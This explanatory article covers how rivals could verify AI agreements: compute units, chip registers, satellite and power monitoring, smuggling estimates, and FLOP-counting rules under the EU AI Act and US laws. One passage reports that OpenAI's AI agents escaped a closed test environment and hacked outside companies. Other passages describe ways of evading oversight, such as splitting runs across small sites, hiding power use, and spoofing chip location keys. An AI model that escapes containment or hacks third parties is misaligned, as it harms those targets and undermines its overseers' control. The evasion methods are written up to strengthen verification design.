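# Verification parameters for AI agreements: what to measure, who measures it, and how much error to allow

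## What a verification parameter is and why rivals must agree on it

In an international agreement, verification is how one party gains evidence that another is keeping a commitment. In arms control, the United States and the Soviet Union checked each other's arsenals because neither would cut its own on trust. Researchers now ask whether rivals could similarly check promises about artificial intelligence, such as a promise to test each new AI model for dangerous abilities before releasing it, or to train no model above a certain size.

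Two governments or companies may each prefer that both slow down, yet both race because each fears being the only one to slow. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and Axios applied the label to AI laboratories in *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) argue that good verification can help rivals in this position reach a workable agreement. Their example is the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, which became possible after new ways of verifying missiles widened the range of realistic deals.

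Access to information is of little use if the two sides disagree about what they are measuring. When two rival states count computing work differently, one can honestly report that it kept the agreement while the other honestly reports a breach. To avoid this, the parties agree in advance on verification parameters. A verification parameter is a measured quantity together with its unit, its scope, the method of measuring, the party that measures, the reporting interval and the tolerance. The tolerance is the difference between a declared and a measured value that the parties agree not to treat as a breach.

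### From declaration to finding

Computer scientists have used the terms Prover and Verifier since the 1980s, and Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) apply them to treaties in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*. The Prover is the party whose conduct is being checked, either a company or a government that answers for the companies on its territory. The Verifier is the party that checks, either a government body or a third party such as an international inspectorate. In a treaty between equals, each state is both Prover and Verifier.

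The Prover first declares, in confidence, which large groups of AI chips it owns and what it has used them for. The Verifier then takes its own measurement, or tests the Prover's, and compares the result with the limit in the agreement. The Verifier finds compliance or a breach, or the result is too ambiguous to call, and the cycle repeats after an agreed interval. Baker and colleagues divide the Verifier's job into establishing that the declared uses are true and within the rules, and establishing that there are no undeclared uses. Both are necessary because an accurate report on nine data centres is of little use if the Prover has a tenth that it did not declare.

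None of this yields certainty. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, speak only of "greater confidence". Baker and colleagues imagine a Verifier that accepts being 90 percent sure. When findings are ambiguous, they suggest that the Verifier first ask for clarification, then investigate, then demand more intrusive checks or a temporary halt to some of the chips. If the Prover refuses all cooperation, the Verifier can treat the refusal as a sign of a violation, as nuclear inspectors do.

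Monitoring means gathering information, and it needs no agreement. A satellite can photograph a building site whether or not the owner has promised anything. Monitoring becomes verification when somebody compares the information with a commitment. Enforcement is the response to a breach, such as sanctions. The nuclear system separates verification from enforcement. The International Atomic Energy Agency verifies, then refers apparent non-compliance to states, mainly through the UN Security Council, and the states decide what to do. Some AI proposals would combine the two. For example, a chip that physically cannot run forbidden work would both check a rule and enforce it.

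### What there is to measure

Developers build AI models on AI chips, processors that do a huge number of simple calculations in parallel. They install thousands of these chips in data centres, large buildings with ample power and cooling. The unit of computing work is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. The figure 10^26 FLOP, a one followed by 26 zeros, often comes up in debates about limits. Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip, performs about 10^15 operations a second at its rated peak, so 30,000 of them running at 40 percent of that peak would take a little over three months to reach 10^26.

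In pretraining, a model learns to predict text from a very large collection of it. In post-training, developers build the model's skills and behaviour, mainly through reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Kaplan, chief science officer at Anthropic, a leading AI laboratory, credits post-training with teaching models to solve science problems, write code and act as helpful and honest assistants. Inference means running a finished model, whether for customers or for the developer's own research.

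Most proposals for verifying AI agreements start with the chips. *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by the UN Scientific Advisory Board, a panel of independent scientists, gives the reasons. Advanced AI needs many chips, and the computing used to train frontier models has roughly doubled every six months for a decade. Large clusters are physical, so they are easier to find than data or algorithms, which anyone can copy. Inspectors can also measure the hardware's capabilities. Ownership is concentrated, and a single manufacturer, TSMC, makes about 90 percent of the most advanced chips. By contrast, the board judges that current techniques cannot reliably verify a model's inner workings to an outsider, and that many properties are hard even for the developer to establish.

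The board thinks parties could verify properties that are more external now or soon. It lists the amount of computing power and how it is divided between training and inference, where the chips are, where the training data came from, and whether a developer followed its declared safety tests. The evidence could come from human auditors, software records that are hard to falsify, mechanisms in the hardware, or employees with legal protection to speak.

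### What a one-line rule leaves open

Two honest engineers could disagree about whether a developer had broken a rule against training runs above 10^26 FLOP, even though the number makes the rule look precise. Some AI laws already contain thresholds of this form.

Rivals might disagree about which operations count. A developer uses computation for pretraining and post-training, but also for failed attempts, small experiments, and running older models to generate training data for the new one. Chips can perform more operations per second when they use 8 or 4 bits per number instead of 16, and rivals might disagree about whether these less precise operations should count the same. Some training programs also repeat calculations to save memory, so the chips perform more operations than the mathematics of training requires.

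It is also unclear where one run ends. Suppose a developer trains a model with 6 × 10^25 operations, stops, and three months later begins a second run of the same size from the first model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned. Each run is legal on its own, but together they use 1.2 × 10^26 operations, a fifth over the limit. A developer could also spread a run over several data centres so that no single site looks unusual. Harack and colleagues, who deliberately make pessimistic assumptions, assume that developers will be able to do this with little loss of efficiency.

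The developer knows the true count but also has the strongest reason to misreport it. Under one scheme in the UN board's brief, developers would notify their government or an international body before a large run, and the company that rents out the chips would check the notification before granting access. This check would not cover a developer that owns its data centres, because it does not need to rent chips.

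The frequency of reporting matters because a large training run takes months. With yearly reports, a developer could finish a forbidden model and deploy it long before anyone compared the reported figure with the limit. Daily reports would remove that delay, but they might also let a rival follow the research as it happens.

Rivals must also agree on how much error to allow. Suppose the developer declares 9.5 × 10^25 operations, and an inspector working from electricity use estimates 1.1 × 10^26, give or take 20 percent. The estimate is over the limit, but the declared figure is well within the estimate's margin of error. If the agreement sets no tolerance, the accuser will call this a breach, the accused will call it noise, and both will have a reasonable case. Baker and colleagues warn that methods based on sampling and approximation may fail to separate small violations from statistical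 noise. Small violations can also add up if a Prover does some undeclared work in a known data centre and more in a hidden one. As a buffer, they propose setting the threshold for each separate check below the overall limit, perhaps at half of it.

Each of these gaps corresponds to a part of the parameter. Filling them in turns the slogan into something that two parties could sign.

| Part | What the parties settle | An illustrative answer for the 10^26 rule |
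|---|---|---|
| Quantity and unit | What they count, and in what units | Arithmetic operations, each counted once whatever the number format |
| Scope | Which activities, and whose | Pretraining and post-training of a model, plus those of any earlier model whose weights it inherits |
| Method | How they obtain the figure | Training records, compared with the chips' power use |
| Measurer | Who obtains it | Inspectors from a joint body |
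| Tolerance | How large a discrepancy they excuse | 15 percent |
| Reporting interval | When the Prover reports | Monthly, and before any run likely to pass 10^25 |

The table omits the limit because that is a separate decision. Parties can agree on how to measure before they agree on how much to allow, and they can later change the limit without renegotiating the method. An early survey of the field, *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024), left to future research how an inspecting agency should handle disputes over non-compliance. Many of those disputes would be about one of the rows above, and they are easier to settle before anyone has been accused.

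### Validity and verifiability

A complete parameter can still be a bad one. It should also be valid, meaning that it tracks the danger that worries the parties, and verifiable, meaning that a rival can check it without taking the Prover's word. Baker and colleagues stress the difference between the two. Even solid proof that a developer trained a model with fewer than a set number of operations doesn't show that this limit prevents the harm.

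Counting operations does fairly well on verifiability but less well on validity, because algorithms improve and a fixed cap therefore permits more capable models over time. Pretraining loss, the average error of a pretrained model in predicting unseen text, misses capability gained later in training. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3. Their losses were roughly the same, but their capability scores were 127 and 149, and much of the gain came from reinforcement learning, which happens after loss is measured. A limit on pretraining would also give laboratories a reason to do more reinforcement learning. A quantity that tracks danger well enough can therefore become a worse measure once laboratories are trying to stay under a limit on it.

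At the opposite extreme, regulators could cap the risk itself. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) calls caps on computing and capability "imperfect proxies" for lowering risk. Its ideal domestic regime would instead limit existential risk (the chance of human extinction or a comparable catastrophe) directly, for instance to less than 1 percent per month. No measure could be more valid, since this is the risk regulators want to reduce. But independent assessors would have to estimate it largely by judgment, which the paper concedes leaves the scheme more exposed to government malice or incompetence. Washington and Beijing seem unlikely to accept each other's estimates.

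Tests of what models can do fall somewhere in between. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that every available measure is related but not identical to true capability, and that no scale makes each additional point represent the same amount of improvement. If an agreement set a limit at, say, 150 points, the number of points between a model's score and the limit would therefore not reliably show how much the model could improve before reaching it.

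Validity and verifiability don't always trade off against each other, because parties can often get both by restricting more. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, want a definition of the work that makes AI more capable, so that an agreement can restrict it. They ask that restricting this work should really slow progress, that this should hold even when companies relabel their projects to escape, and that reasonable experts should mostly agree on how to classify a case. A definition that covers everything an AI company does would meet all three criteria. It would be valid and easy to check, but it would also restrict safety research and ordinary products. The harder problem is finding a parameter that is valid and verifiable and still leaves useful work alone.

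Verifiability also depends on who is checking, and when. Unlike a foreign rival, an auditor with legal powers can read a domestic company's logs. Harack and colleagues rate rules on data-centre computation as unverifiable between states today, but verifiable after five years of serious effort. The UN board found much less agreement about mechanisms in the hardware, with experts' estimates ranging from two years and tens of millions of dollars to impossible, so choosing a parameter partly means guessing whether unfinished engineering will work.

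### How the question became practical in 2026

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a closed test environment and hacked into at least two outside companies. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said afterwards that developers might have to pace AI to give society time to harden itself, Axios reported. In this debate, pacing means controlling when developers build AI systems above a given capability.

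A week after the disclosure, on 28 July, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). It had 1,134 signatories at launch (The Next Web, *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*) and later more than 1,170, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. They wrote that competitive pressure keeps any one company or country from slowing down alone, and that the world lacks the technical and governance tools to pace progress across the frontier. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools. Fortune (2026) described the wording as careful and slightly vague, and the letter does not specify any quantity to measure.

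The argument since then has largely been about that quantity. Lifland and colleagues had published four alternative rules by 5 August. In mid-September, leaders of several AI companies called for slower development, and Leicht and Singer (2026) noted in *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* that the industry had no agreed standard for what "paced" meant. It could refer to capability thresholds, the allocation of computing power, or the balance between serving current models and developing new ones. In November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), proposed pretraining loss as a common metric in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. Kaplan replied on 4 December, describing the drawbacks of basing a limit on it.

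These were exchanges among American companies. States have not agreed on any verification parameter for AI. They have no common quantity to measure, and so no agreed method or tolerance for measuring it. China's foreign ministry dismissed the September calls for pacing as fearmongering. Singer attributes this to current geopolitics and thinks the position could change if Chinese companies begin to see evidence of catastrophic risk in their own models.

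## Counting AI chips and the sites that hold them

The simplest thing rivals could agree to measure is how many AI chips each side has and where they are. The number of chips limits what their owner could do, though nobody can tell from a count alone what the owner is doing with them. A Verifier can try to check the count without reading anybody's code.

### One unit for unlike chips

AI chips vary so much in speed that a plain count is close to useless. Analysts therefore convert a mixed collection into H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100s that would have the same computing power. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a group that works on the risk of human extinction from AI, wrote a draft treaty that defines the unit as 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature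 Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, 2025). Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, instead uses 8-bit numbers, on which an H100 manages 1,979 trillion operations a second (*AI Chip Users Documentation*, 2026).

Counting chips in H100 equivalents usually gives about the same total by 8-bit speed as by 16-bit speed, because most AI chips run about twice as fast in 8-bit as in 16-bit. Google's older TPU v4, however, runs at the same speed in both formats. It counts as 0.14 of an H100 by 8-bit speed and 0.28 by 16-bit speed, so a company could halve the total it declares for these chips by choosing the 8-bit measure.

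Larger disagreements appear when the parties measure something other than speed. Suppose a Prover owns 10,000 of Nvidia's old A100s, 20,000 H100s and 50,000 of the newer GB200s. The table uses Epoch AI's figures to convert this fleet, first by 8-bit speed and then by each chip's share of its server's power draw.

| Chip | Number | Each, by speed | Total by speed | Each, by power | Total by power |
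|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 10,000 | 0.32 | 3,200 | 0.64 | 6,400 |
| H100 | 20,000 | 1 | 20,000 | 1 | 20,000 |
| GB200 | 50,000 | 2.53 | 126,500 | 1.44 | 71,900 |
| Whole fleet | 80,000 | | 149,700 | | 98,300 |

Under a limit of 120,000 H100-equivalents, the same fleet would be 25% over if chips were counted by speed, but well within the limit if they were counted by power. An inspector who has an electricity meter but no list of chip models is in effect counting by power, although nobody proposes it as the official unit.

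Counting by memory changes the total even more. When a company runs a finished model, its chips often spend longer fetching numbers from memory than doing arithmetic. Nvidia's H20, a chip for the Chinese market, has little arithmetic speed but a lot of memory. Epoch AI's sales estimates for 2024 add up to about 963,000 H20s, or 144,000 H100-equivalents by speed. Each H20 has 96 gigabytes of memory and an H100 has 80, so by memory they would count as nearly 1.2 million. A state with many H20s would therefore want to count by speed rather than memory, and its rival would want the opposite.

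The connections between chips matter too, since a large training run needs thousands of chips to exchange results constantly. In October 2022 the United States restricted exports of chips that exceeded limits on both arithmetic and connection speed. According to ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which roughly matched the A100 and H100 in arithmetic but had slower connections. Washington later restricted those as well. In Epoch AI's tables, an H800 counts as one full H100 despite its slower connections. Any unit in a treaty would give chip designers the same incentive to design around it, so the parties would need a procedure for revising it.

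The parties would also need to specify which unit they use to measure growth. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its 8-bit computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. The MIRI draft partly avoids this choice by covering any group of chips whose speed or total memory exceeds that of 16 H100s.

### Ways to count

The 2024 survey *Verification methods for international AI agreements* lists ten methods, sorted by the cooperation they require. A state can use five without anyone's permission: satellites and other remote sensing, whistleblowers, energy monitoring, customs data and financial intelligence. Inspections of data centres, chip factories and AI developers require access. Location tracking and automatic reports of forbidden use require chips with special features. The survey also describes ways to evade each method, such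 as using shell companies or cooling a hidden data centre with lake water. The hope expressed in the survey is that some methods will be strong where others are weak.

Sales records are the first place to look because they cover the whole world. Nvidia publishes its revenue from AI computing every quarter. Epoch AI divides that revenue among chip models, estimates prices, and compares the resulting count with Nvidia's statement that it had shipped 4 million chips of its Hopper generation and 3 million of its Blackwell generation through October 2025. For H100s and the similar H200s sold in the last quarter of 2024, Epoch AI's central estimate is 681,000, with a 90 percent range of 580,000 to 797,000. The range for one Google chip, the TPU v5e, is proportionally far wider, at 184,000 to 443,000. For Huawei's chips, Epoch AI has no revenue model and warns readers not to take its ranges too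 literally. An inspector with access to the manufacturers' books could make a much more accurate count. However, sales records show only where a chip first went, and it may since have been resold.

A register of serial numbers tracks each chip after it is sold. Under the MIRI draft, each party would list the location, type, quantity and serial numbers of the chips in every group large enough to be covered, and would update the list at least every 90 days. It would also give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. Broken chips would stay on the list until somebody certified their destruction, since an owner could otherwise write off working chips as scrap. A register is exact if the serial numbers on the machines are genuine. Allen's *Written Testimony* to the US House science committee quotes a press investigation into smugglers who learned that an inspection was coming, copied the serial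 numbers of servers they had already sent to China, and attached them to other machines.

Scher and Thiergart describe visits in which international inspectors count the chips in a data centre and install cameras to make sure none leave. This needs no new technology and has a precedent in the New START treaty, which allowed the United States and Russia 18 inspections a year. The count should be close to exact in declared buildings but is difficult to extend to undeclared ones.

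Satellites can find some of the sites that hold AI chips. A site with more than 10,000 H100-equivalents typically has a large footprint, its own electrical substation and a lot of waste heat. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services could probably locate sites down to about that size. They rate satellites as only somewhat useful for finding sites with 1,000 H100-equivalents and as no use for sites with 100. Satellite images also show the building but not the chips inside, so analysts must infer the number of chips from cooling equipment, heat and paperwork. Epoch AI does this publicly with satellite images and permits. By September 2026, its *AI data centers* covered 86 sites with an estimated 44 percent of the world's AI computing power.

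Power gives a better estimate of the chips inside. An H100 needs about 1,450 watts, including its share of the server and other computing equipment, so 100,000 of them need about 145 megawatts. Converting megawatts back to chips is less precise. OpenAI disclosed that it used 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, which Epoch AI converts to 1.74 million H100-equivalents, with a 90 percent range of 1.25 million to 2.19 million. The uncertainty comes partly from whether OpenAI's figure included cooling and other building loads, and partly from the mix of chips, because one megawatt can run about 690 H100s or enough GB200s to equal 1,210 H100s. Epoch AI's separate estimate from OpenAI's cloud spending was close for 2025, at 1.64 million, but for the end of 2024 it was about 30 percent above the estimate from power.

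All of that assumes the power figure is accurate. A Prover could hide a data centre's power consumption by building the centre inside a power station or by converting an aluminium smelter, which already has the necessary transmission lines. Scher and colleagues suggest that inspectors might have to visit every smelter.

Some researchers would rather have the chips report their own location. Scher and Thiergart describe a scheme in which servers around the world send a message to a chip and time its reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply within a thousandth of a second means the chip is at most 150 kilometres away. The chip signs each reply with a private key, a secret number that only it should hold. This method can reveal a chip's general location without letting a foreigner into the building, which would make it easier for a government to accept. But if somebody extracts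 the key, a different machine can answer from the approved location while the chip works elsewhere. A chip that doesn't answer may be broken, switched off or in a secret laboratory. Most chips already in use lack the necessary protection. Scher and colleagues, citing earlier work on secure chips, expect that it would take two to five years to develop a version that can resist covert cheating by a capable state.

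### Why small sites matter

Distributed training, in which a developer splits one training run among several sites, makes it risky to ignore small data centres. Ignoring them would, though, let inspectors concentrate on a few hundred buildings, most of them visible from space.

Suppose an agreement exempts sites with fewer than 10,000 H100s. A site with 5,000 of them, running at 40 percent of their rated speed, would need about 19 months to perform 10^26 operations. Twenty such sites working together would need 29 days if splitting the work didn't reduce efficiency. In practice it would, but a cheating Prover could accept some loss.

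Scher and Thiergart expect this adaptation. Without restrictions, developers would do their largest runs in a few large data centres, but a ban would push violators towards many small ones. They therefore recommend tracking chips through the supply chain instead of relying on a search for secret buildings. Chips are closer to the activity that the agreement restricts, and they pass through very few factories. A search can miss buildings that are too small to see, and chip tracking misses chips that left the supply chain before tracking began. Scher and Thiergart would use both methods, with more weight on chip tracking.

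### The MIRI draft and its threshold of 16 chips

Scher and colleagues take this reasoning close to its limit. Their draft treaty, led by the United States and China, would halt progress towards artificial superintelligence (AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks). Any set of chips with more capacity than 16 H100s would have to be kept in a declared and monitored facility. Chips count as a set if they are in the same place, connected at more than 25 gigabits a second, or working together over any network. The rule would cover three ordinary eight-chip servers in one building.

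The draft combines this with limits on training. It prohibits new training runs above 10^24 operations and requires approval and monitoring for those above 10^22. For models that existed before the agreement, it prohibits further training above 10^23. Between 50 and 100 models had already passed 10^24 by mid-2025, and developers had published the weights of many of them. Nobody could stop people from using the published models, but it might still be possible to prevent large modifications.

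The chip threshold follows from the training limits. Sixteen H100s running at 50 percent of their rated 8-bit speed take 7.3 days to perform 10^22 operations and two years to perform 10^24. The owner of an unmonitored set could therefore do a little training that should have been declared, but would take a long time to reach the prohibited level. Sixteen H100s also cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the threshold would rarely affect hobbyists. The limit of 10^24 was deliberately set below the 3 × 10^24 operations used to train DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art in August 2025, to leave a buffer against better algorithms.

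Finding every set of 17 chips on Earth would be difficult. The paper estimates how useful each method would be to foreign inspectors and when the parties could expect to have registered clusters of each size.

| Cluster size, in H100-equivalents | Time to reach 10^24 operations | Registered by | Satellites | Power monitoring | Sales records | Inspections |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 0.1 days | Day 1 | Very useful | Very useful | Very useful | Very useful |
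| 10,000 | 1.2 days | Day 1 | Very useful | Very useful | Very useful | Very useful |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Day 10 | Somewhat useful | Not useful | Very useful | Very useful |
| 100 | 117 days | Day 100 | Not useful | Not useful | Very useful | Very useful |
| 16 | 2 years | Year 2 | Not useful | Not useful | Very useful | Somewhat useful |

The 1,000-chip row is the most worrying because a hidden cluster of that size could reach the prohibited level in under two weeks, and remote observation might well miss it. The table also allows two years for the smallest covered sets, which is hard to reconcile with the treaty text, which gives each party 120 days to locate and consolidate every covered set.

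Scher and colleagues call their numbers guesses that need further study, and say the threshold might have to fall to 8 H100s. They would prefer to limit what models can do, but nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it. They also acknowledge that registration may not be enough if a government sabotages the search on its own territory.

They worry most about better algorithms. They cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. If that continued, a threshold of 16 chips would have to drop to about 5 after one year and 2 after two years to give the same protection, and eventually it would have to cover ordinary consumer computers. The draft therefore also bans some AI research, which they say they are "not excited about". The ban would keep the chip threshold useful for longer, but the parties would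 have to verify what thousands of researchers are thinking about, which is much harder than counting servers.

### How many chips exist, and how many are missing

Epoch AI estimates that by the end of 2025, chipmakers had sold AI chips equal to about 20 million H100s, of which about 16 million were operating. The gap is largely due to delay, since a chip can take months to get from the factory to a working data centre. An earlier count, in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*, put cumulative capacity at more than 15 million H100s. A treaty would have to specify whether to count chips that have been sold but are not yet operating. At the end of 2025, that choice would have changed the world total by a fifth or more.

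The stock roughly tripled during 2025. Epoch AI finds that the capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from about sixfold in 2023. Signs of a further slowdown are not statistically significant. A rough extrapolation from these figures suggests the operating stock will exceed 40 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2026. Growth this fast makes any register hard to keep current. At the 2025 rate, the world's stock would grow by about 30 percent in the 90 days that the MIRI draft allows between updates.

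The best evidence on how many chips can escape a control system comes from smuggling into China in violation of American export restrictions. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates with 90 percent confidence that smugglers brought in between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents through 2025. The median estimate of 660,000 would be about a third of China's total computing power. Indictments and investigative reporting already account for nearly 300,000, roughly the low end of the range.

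Earlier estimates were lower and no more precise. In a 2025 paper, the Washington think tank CNAS reported finding 132 listings for restricted chips on three Chinese online marketplaces. The sellers' claimed stock implied about 100,000 H100s as of December 2024, though CNAS called the data patchy. It estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips were smuggled during 2024.

Customs records offer an independent check, because two governments record the same shipment. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. The gap of about $3 billion is consistent with smuggling but doesn't prove it, because customs offices also classify goods differently, and dollar values don't show which chips were shipped.

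These numbers come from a setting with no inspections, no shared register and no duty on the importing country to help. Fewer chips would presumably go missing under a treaty that both sides wanted. But the chips already missing would still be unaccounted for, and a count that is uncertain by more than a million H100-equivalents is a poor baseline for two states that suspect each other. Whether the missing chips could support a dangerous project depends on how many of them one organisation could gather.

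### Whose chips they are

Even a perfect count of chips does not settle which party each chip should be assigned to. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. OpenAI and Anthropic owned almost none of the computing power they used, because they rent it from cloud companies. SpaceXAI owns the data centre Colossus 1, and Epoch AI lists Anthropic as the user. A limit on each company's chips would therefore have quite different effects depending on whether it covered the chips a company owns or the chips it uses.

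The same ambiguity creates a loophole between states. Chinese laboratories could use restricted Nvidia chips without importing them by renting time in data centres abroad. A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 regulates chips by who uses them rather than where they are. It requires licences for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

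If a Singaporean company owns a data centre in Malaysia and rents it to a Chinese laboratory, the chips could be assigned to Malaysia by location, Singapore by ownership or China by use. The MIRI draft makes each state responsible for the chips on its own territory, which is practical because inspectors can visit a building. But if the limit applied to national totals, a state could stay under it at home and rent the rest elsewhere. Counting by user would include those rented chips, but inspectors would then need the cloud company's customer records, and a laboratory could rent through an intermediary. The laboratory could also move its work to another country in an afternoon, long before the next update to the register.

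## Counting the operations in a training run

Laws that single out large AI models use the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, rather than the number of chips. No instrument measures this total directly, so developers and inspectors estimate it from either the model's design or the hardware that trained it.

### Two estimates of the same run

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, the computer multiplies each of the model's weights, also called parameters, by some input and adds the result to a running total. That is two operations per parameter, so a model with N parameters needs about 2N operations to predict a token. Engineers call this the forward pass. In training, a backward pass follows, in which the computer works out how to adjust each parameter to reduce the error. The backward pass takes about twice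 as much work, or 4N. Each token therefore costs about 6N operations, and training on D tokens costs

C ≈ 6ND

Training a model with 10^11 parameters on 2 × 10^13 tokens takes about 6 × 10^11 × 2 × 10^13 = 1.2 × 10^25 operations.

The hardware-based estimate doesn't require any knowledge of the model:

C = number of chips × peak speed × utilisation × time

Utilisation is the share of peak speed that the chips achieve. Suppose the developer trained this model on 10,000 H100s for 35 days, or about 3.02 × 10^6 seconds, at 40% utilisation. The H100's 16-bit peak speed is 9.89 × 10^14 operations per second, so the total is 10^4 × 9.89 × 10^14 × 0.4 × 3.02 × 10^6, which is again about 1.2 × 10^25 operations.

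The estimates agree here because the utilisation is known. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, gives a typical range of 20% to 60% for language models. With the same chips and dates, that range puts the total between 6 × 10^24 and 1.8 × 10^25 operations. An inspector who knew only the number of chips and the length of the run could not tell whether it had passed 10^25.

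The European Commission (2025) explains how to count operations in its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models*, with worked examples from real models. The documentation for one of them gives 370,000 hours on H100s. The Commission had to guess the utilisation, and its assumption of 50% gives 6.5 × 10^23 operations. At 20%, the total would have been 2.6 × 10^23.

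Counts also differ because some training programs repeat calculations to save memory. If a program repeats the whole forward pass, the chips perform 8N operations per token instead of 6N, and the total for the run above rises to 1.6 × 10^25 operations. The Commission leaves this repeated work out of the total, but an inspector who infers operations from power use would include it.

The model-based formula can also give the wrong total. Many recent models are mixtures of experts, which use only some of their parameters for each token, so N should be the number of active parameters. If a model has 10^12 parameters and uses a tenth of them for each token, counting all of them makes the total ten times too high. The formula also omits some of the computation that relates distant words in long texts, though this matters less. For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, Erben and colleagues get 3.8 × 10^25 operations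 from the simple formula and 4.06 × 10^25 from a detailed calculation.

Across 23 pairs of estimates, Erben and colleagues found that the two methods differed by a factor of 1.4 on average. They would require developers to report both estimates, partly because a large gap could reveal undercounting, and then average them. But they specify the geometric mean in the main text of their study and the harmonic mean in the annex. Suppose a developer's estimates are 8.5 × 10^24 and 1.19 × 10^25, which differ by the typical factor of 1.4. The geometric mean is 1.006 × 10^25 and the harmonic mean is 9.92 × 10^24, so the run exceeds a limit of 10^25 only if the geometric mean is used.

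Erben and colleagues prefer the hardware-based estimate if a regulator can use only one method. Developers guard the size of a model and its training data more closely than the number of chips and the length of the run, and a company that rents out the chips could confirm those last two figures. But a hardware total includes everything the chips did. If the rules exempt some activities, only the model-based method can separate them, unless the developer runs the exempt work on different machines.

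### The thresholds in law

Under the EU's AI Act, as published in July 2024, regulators presume that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of knowing that a model will exceed this threshold. It must also evaluate the model, reduce any systemic risks, report serious incidents and maintain good cybersecurity. A developer can argue that its model doesn't belong in this class, but it bears the burden of proof and must comply in the meantime. The Commission can also place a model below the threshold in this class.

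EU legislators amended the AI Act in 2026, and it will take full effect in 2028, according to the European Parliament Research Service's *AI Act* (2025). Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the market, and fine their developers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Its AI Office sent developers their first formal requests for information on 24 August, Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

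American rules have mostly used a threshold ten times higher. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI set it at 10^26 operations, and President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, as Caputo recounts in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025). California then adopted the same figure in SB 53, signed in September 2025, and New York did so in the RAISE Act, signed that December. California's law counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning toward the total, as well as the original run.

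All of these thresholds trigger duties such as reporting and testing, whereas the cap of 10^24 in the MIRI draft treaty prohibits larger training runs.

### What a 30% margin does near the line

The Commission's guidelines let a developer use any estimation method, provided that the developer's best judgement is that the result is accurate to within 30% "of the reported estimate". They allow this margin because precise figures can be hard to get, particularly before training has finished. Developers must also document their assumptions and the uncertainty.

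Suppose a developer declares 9.9 × 10^24 operations, just below the threshold. The true total could be anything from 6.9 × 10^24 to 1.29 × 10^25 and still be within the margin. The run in the worked example used 1.2 × 10^25, 20% over the threshold. Its developer could declare 9.3 × 10^24 and be within the margin, because the true figure is only 29% higher.

Because the margin is 30% of the reported estimate, a run declared below the line of 10^25 operations can have used up to 1.3 × 10^25. If the margin were 30% of the true total, the run could have used up to 1.43 × 10^25.

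If the parties were rivals, a developer that could defend several sets of assumptions would have good reason to choose the set that gave the lowest total. Switching from one standard method to the other changes the estimate by about 40% on average, which is more than the 30% margin. The parties could compensate by requiring notice of any run declared above 7.7 × 10^24 operations, since 1.3 times that figure is about 10^25. They would then receive notices about some runs that had used only 5.4 × 10^24 operations.

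### What belongs in the total

The choice of which operations to count can change the total by much more than 30%. The Commission's general rule is to count all computation that contributed to the model's capabilities. Erben and colleagues would count an operation only if it directly changes the final model's parameters or creates training material that depends on that model's current state. The two rules give the same result for most activities but differ on synthetic data, which is training text generated by another model.

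| Activity | Included by the Commission? | Included by Erben and colleagues? |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | Yes | Yes |
| Generating private synthetic data | Yes, even samples the developer discards | No, if the data could also train other models |
| Generating public synthetic data | No | No |
| Training a larger model that teaches this one | No | No |
| Failed experiments | No | No |
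| Arithmetic on 8-bit or 4-bit numbers | Yes, at full weight | Yes, at full weight |
| Running the finished model for customers | No | No |

In reinforcement learning, the model generates the attempts it learns from, so generating them is part of training. Erben and colleagues give the example of AlphaGo Zero, which learned the board game Go by playing against itself. It used about 5.4 × 10^13 operations to search for each move and only about 10^11 to learn from it. A rule that counted only the learning step would have missed more than 99% of the operations.

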